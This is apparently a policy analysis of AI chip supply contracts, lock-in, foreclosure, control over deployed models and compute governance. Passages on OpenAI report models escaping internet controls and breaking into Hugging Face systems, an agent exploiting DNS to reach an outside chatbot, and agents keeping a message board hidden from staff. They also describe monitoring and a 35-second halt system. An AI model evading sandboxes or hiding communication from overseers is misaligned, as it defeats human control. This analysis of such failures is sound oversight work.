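
*Lock-in* is the difficulty of leaving a supplier: rewriting kernels, replacing tools and getting out of contracts. The technical work is getting easier. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving models, used to need Google's own JAX framework to run on TPUs. New versions work directly with PyTorch, and Tom's Hardware reports that most models need no rewriting for JAX. Coding models can also now write many of the kernels.

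Contracts have become the more expensive part of switching chips. If Anthropic spends less than the agreed minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. Sean spreads the minimums evenly over the contracts and gets $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. The total is about $34 billion a year, while Anthropic's compute bill is about $39 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. Even if Anthropic could move Claude to any chip immediately, it would still owe these companies most of what it now spends on compute.

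*Hold-up* happens when a supplier demands worse terms once the buyer has committed. The buyer's cost of leaving limits how much more the supplier can demand. If moving to another chip would cost a developer $2 billion, its supplier can charge almost that much more before the developer is better off switching.

A long contract prevents hold-up only for the capacity it covers. Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling every year, so it is constantly negotiating for more, often with suppliers it already depends on. Outsiders can't tell whether the terms are getting worse, because Anthropic blacked out the price of each group of chips in the contracts it published (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

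Some worse terms are already in the contracts. Broadcom will let Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of rent on its chips with *notes*, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so a dollar of rent deferred for five years would grow to $1.56 at the normal rate and $1.90 at the higher one. Broadcom does not sell a rival model, so the higher rate is ordinary protection for a lender, but it would make Anthropic's hardware more expensive when the company was in trouble.

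A developer can depend on a rival without using in-house chips, if the rival owns the GPUs it rents. Anthropic's most exposed contract is for Nvidia GPUs rented from SpaceXAI, which develops the competing Grok models. Spending under the agreements is due to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI could then threaten to withdraw the capacity or ask for more money. Anthropic could also cancel, which would leave SpaceXAI needing other customers for expensive machines.

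### When withholding chips would pay

*Foreclosure* is withholding supply to weaken a rival. A chip owner could refuse to sell outright, but it could also deliver late, keep the newest generation for itself or set a price that leaves the rival unable to compete. Unlike a supplier in a hold-up, which wants more money from the buyer, a supplier that forecloses gives up some of the buyer's money in the hope of winning the buyer's customers.

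OpenAI's refusal to sell Jalapeño is hard to call foreclosure. Other developers haven't built services on the chip, and they can all buy from Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon. Jalapeño affects them mainly by using memory and manufacturing capacity that other chips also need.

Competition economists compare what a supplier would lose by withholding with what it would gain. Withholding pays if

s × m > c

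Here c is the profit the chip owner gives up by not supplying the chips, m is the profit it would make if it won all the customers the rival could no longer serve, and s is the share of those customers it would win.

Suppose a rival spends $10 billion a year on the owner's chips and the owner's margin on them is 40%, so c is $4 billion. The rival uses the chips to earn $20 billion in revenue, which is about the same ratio of revenue to compute spending that Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026. If the owner could serve all these customers and keep half the revenue after costs, m would be $10 billion. Withholding the chips would then be profitable only if more than 40% of the customers switched to the owner. If a quarter switched, the owner would gain $2.5 billion and lose $4 billion.

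The answer changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Share of customers needed |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 40% |
| Rival replaces half the chips | 80% |
| Chip owner holds 15% of the rival | 55% |
| Both | 95% |
| Shortage, so other buyers want the chips | Any |
| Shortage, and a 15% stake | 25% |

If the rival can find half the capacity elsewhere, it loses only half its customers. This cuts m to $5 billion, while the chip owner still gives up $4 billion of profit on the chips. If the chip owner also holds a 15% stake in the rival, and the rival makes $10 billion on these customers after paying for compute, the chip owner loses another $1.5 billion.

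A shortage has the opposite effect, because the owner can sell the withheld chips to someone else at the same price, except for those it needs to serve the customers it wins. If it won them all, it would make $10 billion from them and give up $4 billion of profit on chips, a net gain of $6 billion. It would come out ahead however few customers switched if it had no stake in the rival, but with the stake it needs a quarter of them to switch.

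The share Google could expect is unknown. Customers who gave up Claude could also go to OpenAI, smaller developers or open-weight models, and OpenRouter traffic is already spread over many such providers. A share between a fifth and a third seems plausible. If so, withholding chips would lose Google money in normal conditions and might roughly break even in a shortage like the current one.

The sum is less reliable in AI development because a developer that loses chips does not have to turn customers away immediately. According to Downing, less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers and most of the rest went on research, so Anthropic could cut research first. Few customers would then leave in the first year, but the next Claude would be worse or later, and the chip owner would gain only when customers noticed.

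The other problem is how to value leadership in AI. A company that expects the best model to earn enormous profits in the 2030s would set m far above any current margin, and might give up several billion dollars of profit on chips. Pichai's statement that Google comes first is consistent with this, but also with a company that needs its own chips. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a supplier wants to hurt a rival or has run short.

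So far, Google does not appear to be using its chips to shut out rivals. It has agreed to supply Anthropic with more capacity, has invested billions of dollars in the company and is now selling TPUs to other competitors. This is strong evidence about Google's current interests, but weaker evidence about what it would do if Claude were taking many more of Gemini's customers.

### What protects the buyer

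Anthropic's main protection is its ability to use several kinds of chip. It runs workloads on Trainium, TPUs and both Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, and its software assigns each task to suitable hardware. The company says this took years of significant investment, so a smaller developer may not have the same option. Using several kinds of chip lowers costs and makes a threat to leave a supplier more believable. It helps less in a shortage, when no other supplier has a spare gigawatt. Anthropic also still depends on rivals, since Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI all have their own models.

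Anthropic is also setting up data centres under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the sites and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment. Forlini reports that the company expects the programme to be a growing share of its compute investment. The programme reduces Anthropic's dependence on cloud companies to operate its data centres. But if the equipment is TPUs leased through Broadcom, Anthropic will still depend on Google for the next generation of chips. Anthropic's own chip could eventually remove that dependence too, though the company would still need a manufacturer and memory.

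Long contracts give more certainty. Anthropic's contract with Google runs to 2033 and its contract with Amazon to 2036, and Anthropic can end either one only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. The minimum payments give the suppliers a reason to deliver, because they earn the money only as they hand over capacity. Contracts are less useful against delay. Anthropic's contract with Microsoft lets it cancel capacity that never arrives, which saves money but does not replace the missing chips.

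The suppliers' shares in Anthropic give them a reason to want it to do well. In 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares and Amazon about $5 billion, on top of earlier investments. Their agreements cap Google's holding at 14.99% and Amazon's at 12%, but each can waive its own cap. In the example above, a stake of this size raises the share of customers the chip owner needs from 40% to 55%, so it is a useful deterrent but not a decisive one.

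The suppliers' shares carry little formal power. Anthropic describes the holders of its non-voting stock as mainly strategic business partners, and a company owned by Anthropic's founders will have 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote. A separate trust elects most of the directors. Suppliers have more influence through money they have promised but not yet paid. Google has offered up to $20 billion more, depending partly on revenue targets. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. If Amazon's chips came late, Anthropic might have to wait for both the capacity and the money.

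Google would also hurt its reputation if it cut off a TPU customer to help Gemini. It now has nearly 100 TPU customers, and all of them would notice. Oracle and Meta would struggle to build services on a chip whose designer had done that. The more widely Google sells TPUs, the more it would lose by withholding them from a competitor, and the formula doesn't include this loss.

### What competition authorities have found

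Competition law gives a buyer limited help against a supplier that refuses to sell. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court confirmed that companies are generally free to choose whom they deal with. It treated *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a company had ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller rival, as a narrow exception. Under the European Union's *Bronner* judgment (1998), refusing to supply a rival breaks competition law only if, among other things, the product is indispensable to that rival. Because several makes of accelerator are on sale, a developer would find it hard to prove that any one of them is indispensable.

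Under these rules, a company that has never sold its chip faces less legal risk than one that sells it to rivals and then stops. OpenAI therefore risks little by keeping Jalapeño to itself. Google would find it harder to justify withdrawing TPUs from Anthropic, though a real shortage would be a good reason.

Authorities have mostly examined the partnerships as investments. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The investors received shares of equity or revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to exclude competitors. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and talent, raise the cost of switching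 providers, and give cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. Anthropic now lists similar risks itself. But the staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law, and the study imposed no obligations. Two of the five commissioners dissented from part of it.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered whether it could review the partnerships as mergers, and decided each time that it could not. In September 2024 it found that Anthropic's UK business was too small for Amazon's investment to qualify. In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that UK merger law covers. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained a higher level of control.

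The CMA was more critical of the cloud market itself. In July 2025 it finished a long investigation and found that competition was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK customers' spending, and fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. The CMA imposed no remedy directly, but the investigation ended with a recommendation that it use its newer powers over digital markets to consider giving the two companies "strategic market status", which would allow it to set rules for how they behave.

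The European Commission also decided in 2024 that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was not a merger, because Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. In November 2025 the Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as *gatekeepers* under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest online platforms. It aimed to finish both within about twelve months. In a third investigation, it is examining whether the law's rules suit cloud computing.

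Neither the CMA's recommendation nor the Commission's gatekeeper cases cover Google's cloud, although Google is the largest seller of in-house chips to its competitors. The decisions on Anthropic also predate the 2026 contracts. When the CMA cleared Google's partnership with Anthropic, Anthropic had not yet agreed to lease or buy TPUs on nearly the present scale. An authority reviewing the partnership now would have a much stronger reason to examine who supplies the chips and on what terms, as well as who owns the shares.

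## What control over a deployed model consists of

A supplier that withholds chips can limit how many people a rival's model serves, but this doesn't let it read the model's answers, alter them or turn the model off. Those abilities come from running the machines and the software, and different companies can hold them. Control over a deployed model consists of five powers:

- To decide which models run on the hardware.
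- To see what users ask and what the model answers.
- To change the model or slow it down.
- To stop it.
- To refuse particular users.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, distinguishes between the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it, and the user who sends requests. The host, which runs the data centre, and the designer of the chip also matter here.

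### What gives each power

To run a model, someone has to copy its weights onto the machines and submit a job to the *scheduler*, the program that assigns work to those machines. A developer that keeps its weights secret can therefore prevent others from running its model, while anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model. A host can also exclude a model through its contract with the tenant.

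The chip's designer could add a restriction through *firmware*, the built-in software that operates a chip. Designers can make a chip reject any firmware that lacks their cryptographic signature. But a model reaches the chip as tables of numbers and instructions for multiplying them, so firmware cannot easily distinguish Claude from another language model. To limit a chip to approved models, the designer would have to require signatures on models too, as game console makers do with games. Google has instead worked to open TPUs to models written in PyTorch.

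The power to see what a model is doing comes mainly from the serving software, which handles prompts and answers in readable form and can log them. Its operator can also inspect the model's internal state. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a system that reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts, along with classifiers that watch its internal state. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. A host that only rents out machines normally sees how many chips a tenant uses, how much power they draw and how much data goes in and out. It could often read the machines' memory too, unless the hardware encrypts it, but its privacy commitments may forbid that. Designing the chip gives no better view of the text than the serving software already has, but a chip that makes inference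 cheaper also makes monitoring cheaper.

Changing a model means retraining its weights or altering the instructions and filters around it. Slowing it is simpler, because the scheduler can assign it fewer machines or the host can cap their power. The chip's designer has more influence over slowing a model than over changing it, because firmware sets the chip's clock speed and the designer issues the updates. Nvidia used this kind of power as an ordinary vendor, without running anyone's models, when it sold the RTX 3060 graphics card in 2021. The card's software and firmware detected a common type of cryptocurrency mining and halved the mining speed, though within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. Dangerous requests to a language model would be harder to detect this way than mining, because the model does much the same arithmetic for them as for harmless ones.

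There are many ways to stop a model. The serving software can reject its requests, the scheduler can end its job, and the host can disconnect the network or cut the power. The host can also end the contract, though that may take months. A chip designer could in principle build a remote off switch into the firmware.

Refusing users depends on accounts, identity checks and contracts. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI reserves some of its models' strongest abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences for vetted professionals. It also looks for misuse after the fact by combining evidence from several accounts. The chip plays no part in this, because it processes many users' tokens in one batch and its arithmetic doesn't depend on who they are.

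A company that already runs the data centre therefore mainly gains control over firmware by designing the chip. Friar writes that Jalapeño gives OpenAI "greater control over how our models run", but goes on to discuss control over performance, in terms of throughput, latency, energy and cost. The scheduling and deployment systems that OpenAI designs alongside the chip matter more for the five powers, and a company can also write such systems for chips it buys.

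### Who holds the powers in four arrangements

The table applies to ordinary contracts with no encryption that protects against the host. For the first and third arrangements, it applies only when the developer serves its own model. When Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models in its own cloud, Microsoft takes over some of the powers listed as the developer's.

| Power | A developer's model on merchant GPUs in a rented cloud | Gemini on TPUs in Google's own centre | An OpenAI model on Jalapeño in a partner's centre | An open-weight model on TPUs sold to a bank |
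|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which models run | Developer, within the host's terms | Google | OpenAI, within the partner's terms | Bank |
| See requests and answers | Developer; host sees usage | Google | OpenAI; partner sees usage | Bank |
| Change or slow | Developer; host can slow; chip vendor issues firmware | Google | OpenAI, including firmware; partner can slow | Bank; Google issues firmware |
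| Stop | Developer or host | Google | OpenAI or partner | Bank |
| Refuse users | Developer; host can refuse the developer | Google | OpenAI; partner can refuse OpenAI | Bank |

The columns for rented GPUs and for Jalapeño are almost identical. By designing its own chip, OpenAI takes control of the firmware from Nvidia, but the partner still controls the building and can cut the power. If OpenAI owns the chips, it can take them elsewhere when the contract ends, which strengthens its position in a dispute but doesn't keep the chips running during one.

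Google holds every power over Gemini, but very little of that control comes from the TPU. Ghoshal reports that Pichai told investors in July 2026 that Google was using "both TPUs and GPUs mainly for serving our models". When Gemini runs on an Nvidia GPU in a Google data centre, Google keeps every power except control of the firmware.

In the bank's column, the companies that made the chip and the model have almost no power over either. Google could withhold firmware updates and repairs, but this would hurt the bank over years, not minutes. Google has not described its terms for selling TPUs, so outsiders can't rule out further controls. The model's developer has no power, and the bank can even retrain the model. Ansari finds that such *fine-tuning* can remove a model's internal safeguards. Controls outside the model can survive fine-tuning, but here they also belong to the bank.

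Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't always leave the developer in a stronger position. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in 2025 and later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. When talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the department and its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

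In court, the government argued that Anthropic might tamper with future updates. Anthropic replied that once the Pentagon deploys Claude, the company cannot see how the military uses it and has no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). S&P Global reports that the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic could no longer alter the deployed model. The government conceded that it had no evidence Anthropic could update Claude on Pentagon systems without consent, though it said an audit was under way.

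Anthropic had therefore kept only its contract terms and its choices about future versions. Even so, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of the company 2–1 in September 2026. A judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation, made on a different legal basis, unlawful the month before (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Neither side's case depended on who had designed the chips.

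### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company controls its models during research, internal use and public release. It followed a failure in July, when OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

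OpenAI now relies on a central system to stop research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system connects every research job that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes the steps:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model at work. If it finds a problem, it raises an alarm or, in more serious cases, pauses the job.
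2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
3. When the job next asks for inference, the serving software checks whether it still has permission. If not, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the serving software keeps temporary copies of earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the serving software refuses all requests from the jobs that Control Room covers. The halt also works when a researcher's own program has no stop function.

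None of this depends on the chip, because the check happens in software before the chip gets any work, and the delay comes from stored permissions. OpenAI built its halt system for a fleet made up mostly of other companies' chips in other companies' buildings. A faster chip makes the delay slightly worse because the model can write more before it stops. At Jalapeño's best measured speed on Kimi K2.5, a model could write about 24,000 tokens in 35 seconds.

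Deciding to stop a model can take much longer than stopping it. On 20 September, an OpenAI research agent exploited a faulty setting in *DNS*, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The 35 seconds is less than half a percent of that time. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, which probably matters more than shortening the 35 seconds further.

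Control Room covers research, not the service that customers use. OpenAI says its public service is more centralised and already has its own way to withdraw a model in an emergency.

### Microsoft's refusal of an Israeli military unit

The clearest case of a host refusing service to a customer involves cloud storage as much as AI. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 of Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, announced a review on 15 August and disabled some of the unit's subscriptions, including storage and AI services, on 25 September.

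Microsoft did this without reading the customer's data. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees, Microsoft's president, Smith, explained that the review used only the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. These records supported parts of the Guardian's account, with evidence that the military used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments.

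The refusal came seven weeks after the article. According to the Guardian report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, the unit had apparently moved the data out of the country within days of the article's publication, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups called on Microsoft to go further and suspend all business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military.

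No one has reported that Microsoft's own accelerators played a part, and they probably could not have, since Maia 200 came four months later. Microsoft needed control of the accounts and a contract that allowed it to act, both of which a cloud company that uses only Nvidia's chips also has.

### Does integration make models safer?

One can argue for vertical integration as a safeguard like this:

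1. When the developer, the host and the chip vendor are separate companies, each can treat a danger as someone else's responsibility. A company that holds all five powers can't.
2. Weights that stay on the developer's own machines pass through fewer hands, so they are harder to steal.
3. A company that controls every layer can stop a model without asking anyone.
4. Integration therefore makes deployed models safer.

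The premise about responsibility is the most persuasive, because after an accident it helps if one company has all the records and can't blame a cloud provider. However, a company that is able to monitor its models may not do so. Fortune (2026) reports that before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents worked together for months and left one another notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. The agents made the board out of an internal service for software packages, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident only after that service broke down. OpenAI says that at the time it closely monitored only its highest-risk work.

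A developer also has to be accountable to somebody. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits it to halting development if a model reaches a critical level of risk before the right safeguards exist. Fortune (2026) calls this commitment voluntary, although EU law requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt such a policy. Inside OpenAI, a safety advisory group can review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These bodies can disagree with the people who build the models, but they belong to the same organisation.

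The premise about weights is plausible, since every extra company with access adds staff and systems that could be attacked. But it supports owning the data centre rather than designing the chip. OpenAI's Jalapeño chips will hold its weights in other companies' buildings, much as rented GPUs do now. Integration also does little against a threat from inside, as in July, when the models got out of a research environment that OpenAI itself ran.

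Owning the data centre does little to speed up a halt, because a developer in a rented cloud can already stop its own model through the serving software without asking the host. Ownership does give the developer a second method, cutting the power, which would help if someone had taken over the software. With a separate host, the developer would have to ask that company to cut the power, which is slower, but the host could also do it when the developer didn't want the model stopped.

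### Does integration remove a check?

The opposing argument starts from that last possibility:

1. A separate host or chip vendor can refuse to serve a developer, or report what it knows.
2. It has less reason than the developer to keep a dangerous model running.
3. When the developer is also the host and the chip designer, no such company remains.
4. Integration therefore removes a check on the developer.

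The chip vendor is a weak check on the developer. Once Nvidia has sold a GPU, it usually cannot see what the chip is running. It can refuse future sales, but a developer with a large fleet could keep its current models running for years. Replacing Nvidia's chips with in-house ones therefore weakens the checks on the developer very little. Most of the checks the argument describes are lost when the developer takes over the data centre.

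Hosts are better placed, but they seldom see what a tenant's model does. Microsoft owned the machines but learned from journalists how a customer was using its cloud. A host that runs inference for an AI developer would typically see thousands of busy chips and a large power bill, whether the model was answering homework questions or attacking another company. Some researchers want to give compute providers a formal role as record-keepers and enforcers. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 mechanisms for governing inference already have a technical basis in commercial use, but that they work only if the deployer cooperates. None is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. An integrated company is both deployer and host, so if it were uncooperative, it would also control the host's records.

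The premise about motives is also doubtful, because hosts earn a great deal from their tenants and few would give that up over a suspicion. SpaceXAI rents Anthropic a data centre in Memphis with about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. An analyst quoted in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) estimated that the deal would bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year, including more than $2.5 billion in cash profit.

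Musk has claimed the right to take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg found it unclear whether this right is in the contract. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk alone would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. A competitor with this power might use it for commercial reasons. Musk has also said that SpaceX might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce (The Next Web, *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*). Outsiders might not be able to tell whether SpaceX had withdrawn the chips over safety concerns or because it wanted them for itself.

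Even so, a host's refusal could affect a leading AI developer more than Microsoft's affected Unit 8200. The unit could move its stored files within days, but a developer that lost 220,000 GPUs during a shortage would struggle to replace them and would have to serve fewer people or do less research in the meantime. Hosts rarely use this check, and it depends on outside information, but it could be powerful if a host had good evidence and was willing to lose the rent.

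When a company runs its models on its own chips, its employees can provide some of the same protection as an outside hardware provider, and they see far more. 日本時事新聞 reports that anyone on OpenAI's staff can propose an incident for public disclosure. If colleagues disagree about publishing it, OpenAI's own safety advisory group decides.

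## Outside oversight of inference in data centres

Employees can raise an alarm inside a company, but governments and other outsiders need a way to find out how it uses its models without depending on its goodwill. *Compute governance* is the attempt to oversee AI by way of the chips and data centres it needs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models because it has four properties:

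- Detectable: a large AI data centre takes up a lot of land and electricity.
- Excludable: whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it.
- Quantifiable: officials can count chips and measure their speed.
- Made by few suppliers: one or two companies dominate several stages of production.

Sastry and colleagues made this case mainly for training. They thought regulating every use of a model was infeasible, partly because running a single copy may take only a few dozen chips. But they thought compute governance could still help identify who has the most capacity for inference.

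### Testing the premises on unsold chips

Meta's MTIA chips are a hard case for compute governance because the company keeps them all to itself.

In-house AI chips are about as easy to detect as Nvidia's. A site that draws 100 megawatts needs similar cooling and the same grid connection whichever chips are inside. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Sastry and colleagues point out that inference for customers needs constant internet traffic, while training clusters mostly read data stored on site, so network records can help distinguish the two. But AI agents that work for the company's own researchers produce little outside traffic, so their inference could be mistaken for training. Network records also don't show which model is running or what people ask it.

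A company that owns its chips controls who else can use them, and outsiders have few ways to stop the company itself from using them. To stop a developer from adding Nvidia GPUs, a government could forbid Nvidia to sell them. With Meta's own chips, it would have to impose restrictions on Meta's contractor, on TSMC in Taiwan or on the memory makers, and these would affect only future chips.

When a company keeps its chips for its own use, their number is the hardest thing for outsiders to establish. Epoch AI, for example, estimates the size of Google's fleet indirectly. A company with no chip buyers also has less reason to publish specifications, although OpenAI published them for its Jalapeño chip. Even a complete count of the chips' operations per second would be a poor guide to inference capacity.

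In-house chips depend on a small number of suppliers, whose records could provide a count that does not come from the designer. The main US in-house chips are made at the same foundry as Nvidia's GPUs and use memory from the same makers. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry to which producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of an advanced chip. A chip that goes straight from the factory to its designer would appear in it only once, so the registry would also have to record where the designer installs the chip and when the chip is retired. Huawei's chips, which come from a Chinese foundry, would be missing unless China took part.

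### Compute providers as intermediaries

Governments already use banks to detect money laundering. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar role for compute providers, which would protect AI systems from theft, record who uses large amounts of compute, verify what developers report, and enforce rules by limiting access.

The proposal relies on information that most providers already have, such as bills, power use and network traffic. A provider can use it to estimate how much compute a job used and whether it was training or inference, without reading the customer's code or data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to disguise their work.

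Heim and colleagues also count a company that supplies its own compute as a compute provider, so that a developer can't escape the rules by calling its use internal. But they warn that a provider and developer in one firm have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". The table shows what happens to each role when that firm also designs the chip.

| Role | With a separate compute provider | With one firm as provider, developer and chip designer |
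|---|---|---|
| Secure | Provider protects the developer's weights | Firm protects its own weights |
| Record | Provider keeps its own bills and usage records | Firm has only internal records |
| Verify | Provider compares the developer's reports with its records | Firm checks itself |
| Enforce | Provider can limit or cut off the developer | Firm has to limit itself, or a government has to order it to |

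Security remains effective because the firm has strong reasons to protect its weights from theft. Its records also remain useful if an inspector can demand them. Verification and enforcement lose most of their value because both depend on a second company that can disagree with the firm.

Most of the loss of outside oversight comes from owning the data centre, as with other checks on a developer. The partners that house OpenAI's Jalapeño chips can still record how many there are and how much power they use. A developer that designs its own chip no longer has an outside vendor. When Google runs Gemini on Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia knows how the chips' built-in counters work and can vouch that a chip is genuine, but when Gemini runs on TPUs, Google fills that role itself.

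For such firms, Heim and colleagues suggest extra outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. In the longer term, they suggest licensing compute providers and requiring them to be sufficiently independent of their customers. A strict independence rule would forbid the arrangement under which Google runs Gemini, so the scrutiny and whistleblower scheme are much more likely to happen.

### What the law reaches in late 2026

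The main legal thresholds are based on the number of operations used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari compared these regimes with Britain's non-statutory approach and found that none sets a threshold for inference.

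The gap is smaller for the largest models, because once a model has crossed the EU threshold, the developer's duties continue while people use it. The Act also applies to systems a company uses only internally, with narrow exceptions. But no amount of inference triggers a duty by itself. If OpenAI reached its next goal of 80,000 Jalapeño chips and ran Kimi K2.5 on all of them at the speed it measured, each chip would process 12,700 tokens a second. At about 64 billion operations per token, the chips would together perform 10²⁵ operations in less than two days.

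Extra inference can substitute for training. A developer can have a smaller model make many attempts at a problem, or reason for longer, to get results that would otherwise need a larger one. Ansari lists this among four known ways around training thresholds. Chips that lower the cost of inference make this workaround cheaper.

US export controls depend on how powerful a chip is and where it goes. A TPU that goes straight from the factory to a Google data centre in Iowa and stays there doesn't trigger them, however Google uses it. For years the controls also didn't cover renting, so a Chinese company could use chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS' *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security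 Act* (2026).

The Commerce Department then issued an interim rule to limit remote access to advanced AI chips from certain countries, according to a Bloomberg report of 16 November relayed in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Radar Digital's *US restricts remote access to AI chips and data centers* (2026) reports that the rule requires licences for some cloud operations and that the department also expanded controls on chip exports to five countries, including Brazil. Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, says the rule is meant to restrict China's use of advanced compute.

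The rule can therefore affect an in-house chip that never leaves the United States if its owner rents it to a foreign customer. It is much less relevant to a company that uses its own chips to serve its own models to Americans.

Chip-location bills have a similar limit. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to detect whether exported chips have been smuggled. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers chips "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". An export does not require a sale, so this would presumably include a TPU that Google ships to its own data centre abroad, but not one used in Iowa.

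The Commerce Department could choose among several methods, such as inspections, statements from companies and location signals from the chip. With location signals, trusted servers send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

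The US chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, has said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By 8 December 2026 the House had added the bill to its annual defence bill, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The tracking would show where exported chips are, but not which models they run.

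### Ansari's two taxonomies

In 2026, Ansari published two surveys of technical means of oversight. Each covers 20 mechanisms, sorts them into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates them on the same four-point scale: deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative.

The first, from April, covers hardware. Ansari collected proposals from the literature of 2022 to 2026 and took the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The deployable mechanisms were mostly administrative, such as cloud billing records, physical inspections and export controls. Counters that measure computation on the chip, proof of how a company trained a model, and off-switches built into hardware would be among the most useful for checking a treaty, but all needed research. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another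 four years to spread them widely enough.

The second, from September, covers inference. Ansari examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as it stood in May 2026. Of the 20 mechanisms, 15 already had a commercial basis, including token counts, customer identification, output filters and rate limits. Of the other five, two were near-term, two needed research and one was speculative. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and differed by one point on two.

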